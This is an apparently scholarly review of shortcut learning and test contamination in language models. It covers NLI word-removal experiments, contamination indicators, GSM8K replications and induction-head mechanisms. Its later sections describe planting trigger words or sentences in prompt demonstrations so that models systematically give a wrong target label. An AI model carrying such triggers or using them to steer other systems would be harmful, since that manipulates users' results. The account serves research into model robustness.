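| System | MNLI, intact (%) | MNLI retention without nouns (%) | ANLI, intact (%) | ANLI retention without nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
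| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

Shuffling the words had a similar effect. The four open-weight models retained 32–52% on MNLI, while the two OLMo models averaged only 2% on ANLI. The larger and smaller OLMo models retained almost the same share on MNLI, so size made little difference.

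The gap between the benchmarks fits the cue account but is not strong evidence on its own, because MNLI and ANLI differ in other ways. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed numerals instead of nouns, the open-weight models retained 96–98% on MNLI but only 65–71% on ANLI. ANLI items evidently depend on specific facts more often, so removing nouns might do more damage there even if MNLI had no cues.

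Grok 4.7, the only one of the eight models that reasoned before answering, retained nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that every other system kept at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but their figures for Mistral Large 3 are 36% and 23%, which is less than twice as much. The Grok result comes from a single model and 400 items per benchmark, so it can't establish that reasoning closed the gap.

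The prompts in these tests contained no demonstrations, so the models could not have picked up a cue from solved examples. The researchers then added five demonstrations, either intact or with the nouns removed. OLMo 3 32B retained 72% on MNLI with either kind of demonstration and 70% with none. By contrast, fine-tuning RoBERTa on noun-free data raised its accuracy on noun-free items from 72.8% to 77.7%.

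### When damage makes a model favour one answer

Removing words can also push a model towards a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer on 52% of intact MNLI items and 87% of items without nouns. Its retention on raw accuracy was only 22%, but part of this loss came from this preference for one answer rather than from missing information.

Centred accuracy corrects for such a preference. The model scores each answer by the logarithm of its probability. For each kind of damage, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis average each answer's score over all items, subtract that average from its score on each item, and take the answer with the highest result. These invented numbers show the effect on one item.

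| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score on this item** | −1.1 | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| **Average score over all items** | −2.0 | −0.3 | −2.5 |
| **Centred score** | +0.9 | −0.3 | +0.1 |

The raw answer is "neutral", as it is for most items. But compared with its usual scores, the model gives this item a lower score for "neutral" and a much higher one for "entailment", so the centred answer is "entailment". Centred scoring raises DeepSeek's retention on MNLI from 22% to 49%.

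Centring, one way of calibrating answer scores, does not use the correct labels. It removes only a preference that stays the same across items, and it requires access to the scores. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had no scores for Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7, so Mistral's 36%, the lowest MNLI retention in the table, is a raw figure and may be too low for the same reason as DeepSeek's 22%.

### Looking for the test items in the training data

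Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used three indicators of contamination. For the first, they hid one word of an item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. The model recovered the exact word in 43–70% of items from the sentence-pair tasks, but not necessarily from memory, because most of these words also appeared in the other sentence of the pair and the model could copy them. When the researchers hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%, and MNLI did not stand out from the other tasks.

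The next indicator, Min-K%++, uses the least probable words in a text, since a model should assign them higher probabilities if it has seen the text before. By this measure, the first two rounds of ANLI seemed the most familiar to OLMo 3 32B. The likely reason is that many of their premises appear in OLMo's public pre-training data. A search for exact 13-word sequences found 72% and 71% of the premises from these rounds, compared with 21% of MNLI's. It found only 1–4% of the long hypotheses in either benchmark. ANLI's premises in these rounds come from Wikipedia, so the model had probably seen the source passages and not the test items.

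If familiar text made a model robust, damage should have lowered scores less on ANLI than on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also compared items whose premises they had found with the remaining items, making 80 comparisons across four models, four test sets and five kinds of damage. Seven showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and about 4 would be expected by chance.

This is good evidence that familiarity with a premise doesn't help. It is weaker evidence about memory of whole items, which would require the model to have seen the hypothesis and label as well. The search found too few hypotheses to test them separately. It covered the training data for OLMo 2, an earlier version, and could not detect paraphrased copies. The training data for Qwen and Muse Glimmer are not public, so OLMo's data could only serve as a stand-in.

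### Which items survive the damage

To test the cue account's prediction about individual items, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a hypothesis-only classifier, as Gururangan and colleagues had done, to split MNLI's evaluation items into "easy" ones, which the classifier got right, and "hard" ones. The easy items made up 54.3% of the total.

The three models that were most robust on MNLI lost fewer points on easy items than on hard ones. With the nouns removed, the difference was 7.5 points for OLMo 3 32B, 4.0 for OLMo 3 7B and 2.0 for Qwen3.8-27B. With the premise removed, it grew to 18.1 and 17.0 points for the two OLMo models.

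The pattern reversed when the researchers kept only nouns and verbs. This removed "not", "no" and "never", the strongest cues in MNLI hypotheses, and scores fell 2.3–4.4 points more on the easy items than on the hard ones. Memory of the items would not explain the larger drop on those that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right.

The reversal is less specific to negation than it may seem, because keeping only nouns and verbs removes adjectives and adverbs too. Putting the adjectives back raised Qwen's overall MNLI retention from 34% to 52%, and putting the adverbs back instead raised it to 54%.

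The other five models don't show the same pattern on MNLI. Easy items had an advantage for Muse Glimmer only when verbs were missing or words were shuffled, and for DeepSeek only when the premise was missing. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference. When nouns were missing, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones, the opposite of the prediction. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the hosted models, whose training data are unknown, memorized MNLI. Those models may also rely on cues that a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect, such as word overlap.

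### Items that no model had seen

The most direct test used 368 new items, with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the study, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote the hypotheses for most of them. They followed MNLI's instructions and examples for 168 items, and had to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions, for another 148. The remaining 52 items paired sentences from the first and current versions of new Wikipedia articles. Volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only the items where the labels matched those answers.

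The table gives retention in percent.

| Model | No nouns: MNLI style | No nouns: cue-free | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
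| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

All eight models were more robust on the MNLI-style items than on the other items, and memory of the items cannot explain this. When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested were less robust on the MNLI-style items.

Some of these differences are small. With about 150 items in each style, DeepSeek's four-point gap could easily be chance. The eight models also answered the same items, so their agreement does not count as eight independent results. Most items had only one annotator, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so they keep more content words after everything but nouns and verbs is removed, which could account for part of the reversal.

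Comparing MNLI-style items only with each other avoids the difference in length between the styles. When nouns were removed, scores fell 11–28 points less on items that the old hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly than on the others, and the difference was reliable for seven of the eight models. The hosted models and Grok therefore respond to the cues when they are strong. The cues are stronger here than in the original benchmark, since the classifier scored 65.5% on these items and 54.3% on MNLI.

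Known cues explain only part of the contrast between MNLI and ANLI. When nouns were removed from the items, the models retained 37–57% on the cue-free items, compared with 14–38% on ANLI. Something else must make ANLI more fragile, perhaps its dependence on names and numbers. The models also scored 93–98% on the intact cue-free items, so they can draw these inferences without the known cues.

### When the model already knows the answer

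Results on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with passages of evidence, show a third way models can keep much of their performance on damaged items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis damaged the passages for 1,519 yes/no questions and left the questions intact. They measured performance by AUC, which reflects how well a model's scores rank the "yes" questions above the "no" questions. With no evidence, the models retained 64–89% of their above-chance performance. On MNLI without the premise, the equivalent figure was 26–51%.

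Cues in the questions are an unlikely explanation. A classifier that saw only the questions scored 64.5% on the three most recent test sets, slightly below the 64.9% from always choosing the more common answer. When the passages were reduced to nouns and verbs, the models still retained 83–96% of their performance, compared with 38–47% on MNLI. The models most likely knew the biomedical facts, which is memory of the subject rather than of the test. The researchers found no sign that exposure to the test items made a difference.

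### Where the rule could have come from

RoBERTa learned its cues from MNLI's training examples. A large language model could have learned them from the same examples, during pre-training or later tuning, and then applied them to test items it had never seen, so exposure to a benchmark can create a shortcut without any memory of the test. The model might also have learned from ordinary text that people often use negation to contradict each other. The OLMo models in the study are base versions, which haven't been tuned to follow instructions, so the effect doesn't require that tuning. The study doesn't otherwise show at which stage of training the models learned to use the cues.

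It also used only one prompt template for each task, so it cannot show whether the rule persists when the prompt changes. The rule probably comes from the weights, because the prompts contained no demonstrations, but finding the same rule with a second template would make the case much stronger.

### Mathematics tests with new problems

An NLI item has only three possible answers, so a crude cue can often lead to the right one. When a mathematics problem asks for a number, no single word reveals the answer, but a remembered solution does. *DCR* (2025) makes this point about GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. It estimates a contamination level of 36.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and adjusts the model's accuracy down by the same proportion, from 59.5% to 38.0%. This correction assumes that the model would have got 36.1% fewer questions right without exposure to the benchmark. Testing the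 model on newly written problems is a more direct way to measure the effect of exposure.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems, to match GSM8K in difficulty and size of answer. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other annotators solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes.

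Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, with consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Phi-2 fell by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so memory alone cannot explain its original score.

To see whether the drops came from contamination, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test set. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned it a higher probability, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper's summary gives the same number as a squared correlation, which would mean a stronger link.) But the Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, although their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. The score of Math-Shepherd, a model trained with feedback on individual solution steps, dropped a lot even though the model did not assign the test text an especially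 high probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained on similar problems or chosen the version of a model that did best on GSM8K, either of which would raise the score without training the model on any test item.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, although GPT-4o hardly changed (95.0% and 94.9%). Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation and hypothesise that the models reproduce familiar solution steps instead of reasoning.

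Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov point out in their reply, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), that the new versions can be harder. In the published example template, the total number of toys is between 100 and 500, while the original problem has 62. They estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is about three-quarters the size of the 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark, although it comes from one template.

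When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. Two of these four results may come from errors in the data. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' table, Llama3-8b scored 61% on the original problems and its instruction-tuned version scored 74%, but both scored exactly 74.6% on the new ones. Gemma-7b scored 50% on the originals and its tuned version scored 33%, but both scored exactly 25.6% on the new ones. Ivanova and colleagues also didn't pair each new version with its original in their tests, which makes real differences harder to detect.

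In their appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues defend a test that treats the score on the 100 original problems as exact. Most of the drops are significant by that test, but a score of 88% on 100 problems has a standard error of about three points. They accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open-weight models and accounted for the matching between originals and new versions. Eight models showed a significant change. The new versions contain larger numbers, and after allowing for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

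Długosz and colleagues then reworded the eight demonstrations in the prompt, which had used GSM8K's standard solutions. For five of the eight models, the gap was no longer significant under any of four alternative prompts. For two of these five, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation they saw was patterns learned in training. But the gap appeared only with the familiar wording. If a stored solution did help these models, the prompt affected whether they used it. The researchers concede that general sensitivity to format could produce the same result, and they tested no recent models.

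*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids some of the trouble with larger numbers by counting logical errors separately from calculation errors. When the numbers changed, logical errors rose by 6% for Gemma 2 2B and by about 1% for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B, but fell by 2% for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini. Exposure may have helped some small models, but there is no general pattern.

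Mirzadeh and colleagues found the largest drops in accuracy when they added an irrelevant clause to the problem. In one example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Several models subtracted those five. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% on such problems. This error looks more like a response to a cue than a result of memory, as if the models took the mention of a smaller group as a sign to subtract it.

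*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, an informal replication from March 2026, tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 945 problems with newly written clauses. Accuracy dropped by close to the original amounts. GPT-5.5 was then used to check whether a reasonable reader might think each clause mattered, and only 117 clauses passed as irrelevant. On those problems, accuracy fell by no more than two points, which could be due to chance. The filter may have removed the clauses that mislead models most, and 117 problems is a small sample. But a second, more lenient check with Claude Opus 4.6 kept about a third of the clauses, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

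## How can examples in a prompt create a shortcut without any training?

A shortcut can also appear while a model's weights stay fixed, because the model computes each answer from everything in the prompt, including the demonstrations. Write $C$ for the demonstrations, $q$ for the test item and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for the tokens of an answer. The model gives that answer the probability

$$\Pr(a_1 \mid C, q) \times \Pr(a_2 \mid C, q, a_1) \times \cdots \times \Pr(a_n \mid C, q, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

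Every factor depends on $C$, so swapping one demonstration for another can by itself change the answer. The question is how a rule like "movie means positive" gets from $C$ into the answer.

### How a model copies from its own prompt

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token in the prompt and updates the lists layer by layer. Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head gives each earlier position $i$ a match score $s_i$, turns the scores into weights that add up to one,

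$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

and passes on information from each position in proportion to its weight.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple copying procedure that uses two attention heads. One head, in an earlier layer, adds to each token a record of the token just before it. The other, called an induction head, compares the current token with these records. If the current token is A, and A came before B earlier in the text, the induction head attends to B and makes B more likely to come next. For example, after "Mrs Potter" has appeared once, another "Mrs" makes "Potter" more probable. The model learns this procedure in training and can then apply it to a pair it first sees in the prompt. The procedure works even on random tokens, so it can't be a stored table of word pairs.

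A test item seldom repeats a demonstration word for word, so literal copying would be of little use for classification. But Olsson and colleagues also found induction heads that match more loosely. They gave a 13-billion-parameter model lines such as "March fish: 0" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depended on whether the line combined a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colons, one head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. For "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", even though "grey bird" shares a word with it. Each line consists of an item, a colon and a label, which is almost the same form as a demonstration in a prompt.

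An invented example shows how this could produce a shortcut. A prompt contains two positive film reviews that end in "movie" and two negative ones that don't, and the test item is a negative review. Suppose similarity in meaning gives each negative demonstration a match score of 1, and the positive ones get 0. The head then puts $2e/(2e+2)$, or 73%, of its weight on the negative labels. Now add "movie" to the end of the test review, and suppose the shared word gives each positive demonstration a score of 2. The positive labels now get $2e^2/(2e^2+2e)$, also 73%, so the head favours "positive" although the review is still negative. This switch requires "movie" in both the demonstrations and the test item.

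### Which heads matter

Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning in small models, but only correlational evidence for large ones. They also measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, rather than by its accuracy on a task with examples in the prompt.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured how disabling induction heads affects task accuracy. In one task, Llama-3-8B had to label letter sequences like "X H X H" as "Foo" and random sequences as "Bar". It scored 91.3% with ten demonstrations. Disabling the 1% of heads that scored highest for induction lowered accuracy to 59.7%, and disabling 3% lowered it to 51.5%, about the same as guessing. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads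 left it at 85.9% and 79.7%, respectively. When the researchers kept the induction heads working but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed ones similar to the current token, accuracy still fell to 65.3% and 58.7%.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reached a different conclusion using 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact code for the task as a whole. Adding this code to a model's computation can make it do the task without demonstrations. Disabling the function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling the induction heads, especially in larger models. Some heads score highly as both types. When the researchers left the top function-vector heads intact, disabling induction heads in models with over a billion parameters did about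 as little harm as disabling random heads.

Crosbie and Shutova chose heads by their induction score alone, so some of the damage they saw may have come from heads that do both jobs. This explains their blocked-attention result less well, because that experiment left the heads in place and removed only the links needed for copying. The type of task also matters. "Foo" and "Bar" mean nothing, so a model has to infer the link between sequence and label from the prompt, whereas it already knows many ordinary language tasks. A planted trigger word is closer to the "Foo" case. Copying therefore remains a plausible mechanism for shortcuts from demonstrations, even if it contributes less to in-context learning in general.

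Other work examines where a model stores information from the demonstrations. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) reports that information from each demonstration collects at its label word in early layers, and that later layers use it to form the answer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the result as a memory inside the prompt. About twenty heads in the middle layers store each sentence's class at the position of its label, where the model can look it up. A trigger could mislead such a model by changing what the heads store or what the model looks up.

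The match need not involve the same word either. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words and their meanings instead of single tokens. When they disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. A shortcut based on a concept could likewise work by matching meanings. In an example from Song and colleagues, the negative demonstrations mention cities and the positive ones mention countries, so a model might label a sentence as negative because it names a city, even one that the demonstrations didn't mention.

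### Comparing examples or finding a rule

A model can use its demonstrations by comparing the new item with each of them, or by finding one feature that decides the label. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) designed a test to distinguish these strategies in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. If the test used coloured shapes, the model would see red circles and red squares labelled X and blue squares labelled Y, and would then have to label a blue circle. Colour alone explains all the examples, so a model that follows the simplest rule answers Y. A model that compares items on every feature is as likely to answer X as Y, because the blue circle shares its shape with the red circles and its colour with the blue squares.

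Small transformers trained on artificial data always followed the rule when they had learned the examples in training, but they split evenly between X and Y when the same kind of examples appeared in the context. A language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule from its context, a 7-billion-parameter model did so less, and a 1-billion-parameter model hardly did so at all. Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many such rules, and that only large models learn to use them in context.

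A model that compares examples on every feature will count a planted trigger word they share as similarity, and a model that relies on a single deciding feature may use the trigger if it goes with the label in every demonstration.

Whether a model uses its context at all depends on its training, as Harutyunyan and colleagues found with their bird pictures. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses this with a simplified model that chooses between a predictor based on its weights and one based on its context. The paper identifies properties of the training data that make in-context learning appear and then fade with further training. Fine-tuning a large language model on different sets of prompts produced similar behaviour.

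### Planting a trigger in four demonstrations

Tang and colleagues directly tested whether examples in a prompt can create a shortcut. They used two GPT-2 models and four OPT models, with up to 13 billion parameters. The main tests covered two sets of film reviews (SST2 and MR), a set of product reviews (CR) and a set of social media posts labelled as offensive or not (OLID).

Each prompt had four demonstrations. The researchers picked a target label and added a trigger to the end of every demonstration with that label. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." (The paper gives the word as "water" in its description of the set-up and as "movie" in its results.) The model could then get the target label from either the meaning of the text or the trigger.

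Tang and colleagues built an anti-shortcut test to find out which rule a model followed. They added the same trigger to the test items whose correct label was not the target. If the target was "positive", a negative review would end with the trigger that had appeared only with positive reviews. They measured the model's reliance on the trigger by how far its accuracy fell below its accuracy with ordinary prompts and ordinary test items.

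GPT2-large scored 63.46% on the MR reviews with ordinary prompts, but only 22.01% on the anti-shortcut test with the word trigger. If the trigger had just made its answers random, it would have scored about 50%. Like BERT on HANS, GPT2-large systematically chose the wrong label, and reversing its answers would have made it more accurate than it was with ordinary prompts.

The trigger might have caused this drop by itself, for example by making the reviews sound more positive. Two controls make this unlikely. In one, Tang and colleagues kept the trigger in the demonstrations but tested the model on ordinary items. GPT2-large's accuracy on MR rose by 2.53 points, so the model wasn't giving every item the target label. In the other, they used ordinary demonstrations and put the trigger only in the test items, and accuracy changed by less than four points on every dataset. The large drop appeared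 only when the trigger was in both places, as expected under the copying account.

Tang and colleagues say that all differences in the first control were below 5%, but their table has one exception, a 6.44-point change for GPT2-large on SST2. That change was an improvement, so it doesn't weaken the argument. They also masked words one at a time to measure each word's effect on the answer, and the trigger had a large effect on the anti-shortcut items.

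### Where the trigger stands and how often it appears

With the sentence trigger on SST2, the drop was largest when it came at the end of the text and smallest when its position varied at random. A trigger at the end comes right before the label, where a head that matches preceding text could use it most easily. Tang and colleagues also connect the result to recency bias, a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt.

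The kind of trigger mattered less. Common words, rare words, letter strings and symbols had broadly similar effects, and repeating a trigger word made the drop in accuracy larger. Accuracy also fell noticeably when the demonstrations linked a label with the style of Shakespeare or the Bible and the test item's style pointed to the wrong label. Style is a more realistic danger than an added sentence such as "This is a shortcut.", because someone could choose examples whose style differs between labels without noticing.

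Surprisingly, in prompts with eight demonstrations, a trigger in only one of them caused a larger drop than a trigger in four. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that models are very good at spotting shortcuts. Simple copying can explain why one trigger is enough to have an effect, but four should then have a larger effect. With the invented match scores used above, four triggers would put 73% of the head's weight on the wrong label, and one trigger only 49%. A word that occurs once may be more distinctive, but Tang and colleagues did not test this.

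More demonstrations generally helped. Three of the OPT models had their largest drop with two demonstrations, and the 13-billion-parameter model had its largest with four. The effect remained whether the set of demonstrations gave good, medium or bad results on ordinary items.

Tang and colleagues tried four templates, including one that replaced "Review" and "Sentiment" with "Input" and "Prediction" and one that used "good" and "bad" as labels, and the shortcut caused similar drops in performance with each. An evaluator therefore has to change the demonstrations as well as the template, or they could mistake this shortcut for one stored in the weights.

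### Do larger models follow planted cues more?

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts in prompts, and Song and colleagues repeat the claim in their survey. The table lists the drops this conclusion is based on, in percentage points, first for the word trigger and then for the sentence trigger.

| Model | SST2 | MR | CR | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-base | 0.2 / 4.1 | 0.9 / 8.2 | 2.0 / 42.5 | not reported |
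| GPT2-large | 51.1 / 48.1 | 41.5 / 52.7 | 8.6 / 49.7 | not reported |
| OPT-1.3B | 5.8 / 21.8 | 16.2 / 17.5 | 7.8 / 49.8 | 5.4 / 29.2 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.8 / 27.4 | 13.7 / 17.4 | 3.8 / 58.6 | 3.5 / 20.2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 8.5 / 23.6 | 12.5 / 20.1 | 5.4 / 49.2 | 11.2 / 25.1 |
| OPT-13B | 20.6 / 33.7 | 15.6 / 31.2 | 24.4 / 34.6 | 15.2 / 32.2 |

The word trigger lowered accuracy by an average of 1.04 points for GPT2-base and 33.71 points for the larger GPT-2 model. GPT2-base's small drops on most of the tests don't show that it resisted the trigger. It scored only 50–52% on the ordinary reviews, so it could hardly do the task and had little real accuracy to lose. A score near 50% can still fall if the model follows a cue to the wrong answer. With the sentence trigger on CR, GPT2-base fell from 52.38% to 9.86%, so the smallest model in the study could follow a shortcut very closely.

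The OPT models are a better comparison because all four could do the tasks. The largest model had the biggest drop in six of the eight columns of results, but the drop didn't grow with every increase in model size in any column. With the sentence trigger on CR, the largest model had the smallest drop. Averaged over the four datasets, the drop for the sentence trigger was nearly the same at every size: 29.6, 30.9, 29.5 and 32.9 points from the smallest model to the largest. For the word trigger, the average drops were 8.8, 5.4, 9.4 and 18.9 points, so the evidence for an effect of size comes mostly from one model and one kind of trigger.

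The larger models started from higher scores, so they could drop further and still score higher than the smaller ones. With the sentence trigger, OPT-13B averaged 57% on the anti-shortcut tests, compared with 55% for OPT-1.3B. But with the word trigger, it scored lower, at 71% compared with 75%.

Tang and colleagues also tested information extraction. In one task, the model had to find the name of a film's director. They put "##" around the director's name in the demonstrations and around an actor's name in the test item. OPT-13B had a smaller drop in performance than OPT-1.3B in all four extraction results, although Tang and colleagues say that larger models also have larger drops on these tasks.

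Earlier work by Pan and colleagues, cited by Song and colleagues, still gives a reason to expect model size to matter. Larger models in that work used additional demonstrations to learn new links between inputs and labels, while smaller ones could not. Larger models were also better at finding a feature that decides the label in the 2022 experiments with shapes and colours. A model that can learn arbitrary links from its prompt can learn misleading ones too, but this ability would lead it to use the trigger only if it were biased towards the trigger over the meaning.

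### What later studies add

In 2023, Tang and colleagues published results for GPT-2 and OPT models that had not been tuned to follow instructions. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested instruction-tuned models on NLI and found that larger versions of LLaMA2-Chat relied more on shortcuts, with or without demonstrations. The cues for these shortcuts were in the test items, such as a hypothesis that repeats a clause of its premise. Because the trend also appeared without demonstrations, it is weak evidence about shortcuts that demonstrations create.

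*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) fine-tuned three Llama models on data with planted shortcuts and found that size had no consistent effect. Llama2-13b did worse than Llama2-7b on restaurant and service reviews in which writing style was the cue, and the newer Llama3-8b was not necessarily more resistant than Llama2-7b. The models learned these shortcuts in training, so the result cannot settle the dispute about prompts.

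*In-Context Fixation* (2026) examines the demonstrations themselves and reports that their labels can override the meaning of the item to be classified. Calibrating the answer scores still left 40 percentage points of the effect. This shows that demonstrations can still strongly influence a model's answers, but the influence comes from the set of labels, not from a trigger in the text.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) includes misleading demonstrations among the cues it tests on Gemma and Llama models. Their effect can be hard to measure because the models often answered every demonstration in turn before they reached the test question, so a scoring program that read only the first line recorded the answer to the first demonstration. The choice of scoring rule could make the same model look almost immune or highly susceptible to a cue.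 For one cue, which used squares, the original Llama model's cue-following score was 0.065 if these lists of answers counted as no answer, and 0.539 if the researchers left out the lists that never reached the test question.

These results don't show how a model trained to reason before answering would respond to Tang and colleagues' triggers. Researchers have tested written reasoning with demonstrations whose answer is always A, but the cue in those tests is the answer's position, not a word in the item. The drops measured on GPT-2 and OPT are good evidence that demonstrations can create a shortcut without training, but we can't infer much from them about how often this happens in current systems.

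### When the demonstrations fit two rules equally well

When a prompt contains a planted trigger, the model can follow either of two rules. In 2023, Si and colleagues studied this kind of ambiguity with two versions of GPT-3: the original Davinci model and text-davinci-002, which had different pre-training data and further training to follow instructions.

Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight labelled 0 and eight labelled 1, and two features predicted the label perfectly. For example, every review labelled 1 might be positive and end in an exclamation mark, while every review labelled 0 was negative and ended in a full stop. The test items separated the two features, as in a positive review that ends in a full stop. For a feature $h$, Si and colleagues counted the test items on which the model's answer $f(x)$ agreed with that feature, and divided by the number of test items, $n$:

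$$A_h = \frac{\#\{x : f(x) = h(x)\}}{n}$$

The scores for the two features add up to 100%, so 50% for each means no overall preference. Si and colleagues shuffled the demonstrations and calibrated the labels to limit recency bias and the tendency to repeat the most common label.

| Intended feature and competing feature | Davinci follows the intended feature (%) | text-davinci-002 follows it (%) |
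|---|---|---|
| Sentiment or final punctuation | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| Sentiment or the presence of certain words | 95.5 | 97.8 |
| Sentiment or source (film site or restaurant site) | 56.1 | 92.4 |
| Entailment or word overlap | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| Entailment or negation | 58.1 | 65.3 |
| Entailment or genre of the text | 11.5 | 65.9 |

Both models relied much more on sentiment than on punctuation or individual words. In NLI, however, Davinci usually relied on word overlap rather than entailment, and text-davinci-002 usually did the reverse. Both models received the same kind of ambiguous prompt, so the difference must come from what they had learned beforehand, not from the demonstrations. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks, but the two models also differ in their pre-training data, and the study doesn't establish how either tendency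 arose.

The preference for sentiment over certain words also seems to appear in Tang and colleagues' results, though it is weaker there. In their anti-shortcut test, OPT-13B scored 75.4% on SST2 with the word trigger. If every item in that test carried the misleading trigger, this accuracy means the same as Si and colleagues' score for sentiment, and OPT-13B followed sentiment about three times out of four, less often than Davinci. Differences between the studies could explain the gap. The GPT-3 models were much larger and had 16 demonstrations instead of four, and the words could appear anywhere in the review, while Tang and colleagues always put their trigger at the end.

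Si and colleagues then changed half of the demonstrations so that only one of the two rules still fitted. With eight examples in which punctuation predicted the label and sentiment did not, text-davinci-002 still followed sentiment on 98.0% of the test items, and davinci did so on 73.1%. When the source of the review predicted the label instead, text-davinci-002 followed the source on 99.3%. Training therefore affects which features a model picks up from its demonstrations, even when the examples contradict the feature it would otherwise use.

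The labels could also affect which feature the model followed. When the demonstrations fit both entailment and genre and the labels were 0 and 1, text-davinci-002 followed genre on 34.1% of the items. Si and colleagues then kept the demonstrations ambiguous but added the question "Source?" and replaced the numbers with genre names, such as "government" and "fiction". This raised the rate to 96.6%. A similar change did not make the model follow word overlap more often. That rate went from 39.2% to 36.1% when the question became "Overlap?" and the labels became "yes" and "no".

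## When rewording a prompt changes the score, what has been measured?

When Si and colleagues added the question "Source?" to their ambiguous demonstrations, it made sense for GPT-3's answers to change, because the question indicated which feature mattered. But scores can also change when the new wording adds no information, sometimes after only a colon is deleted. The three main explanations for this make different predictions.

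| Explanation | Example | What an evaluator should see |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored preference:** the wording triggers a preference in the model's weights | Lettered options make the model lean towards A | Errors pile up on one answer, and correcting for the preference reduces them |
| **Changed task:** the new wording asks for something else | "Source?" appears where there was no question before | A careful person would also answer differently |
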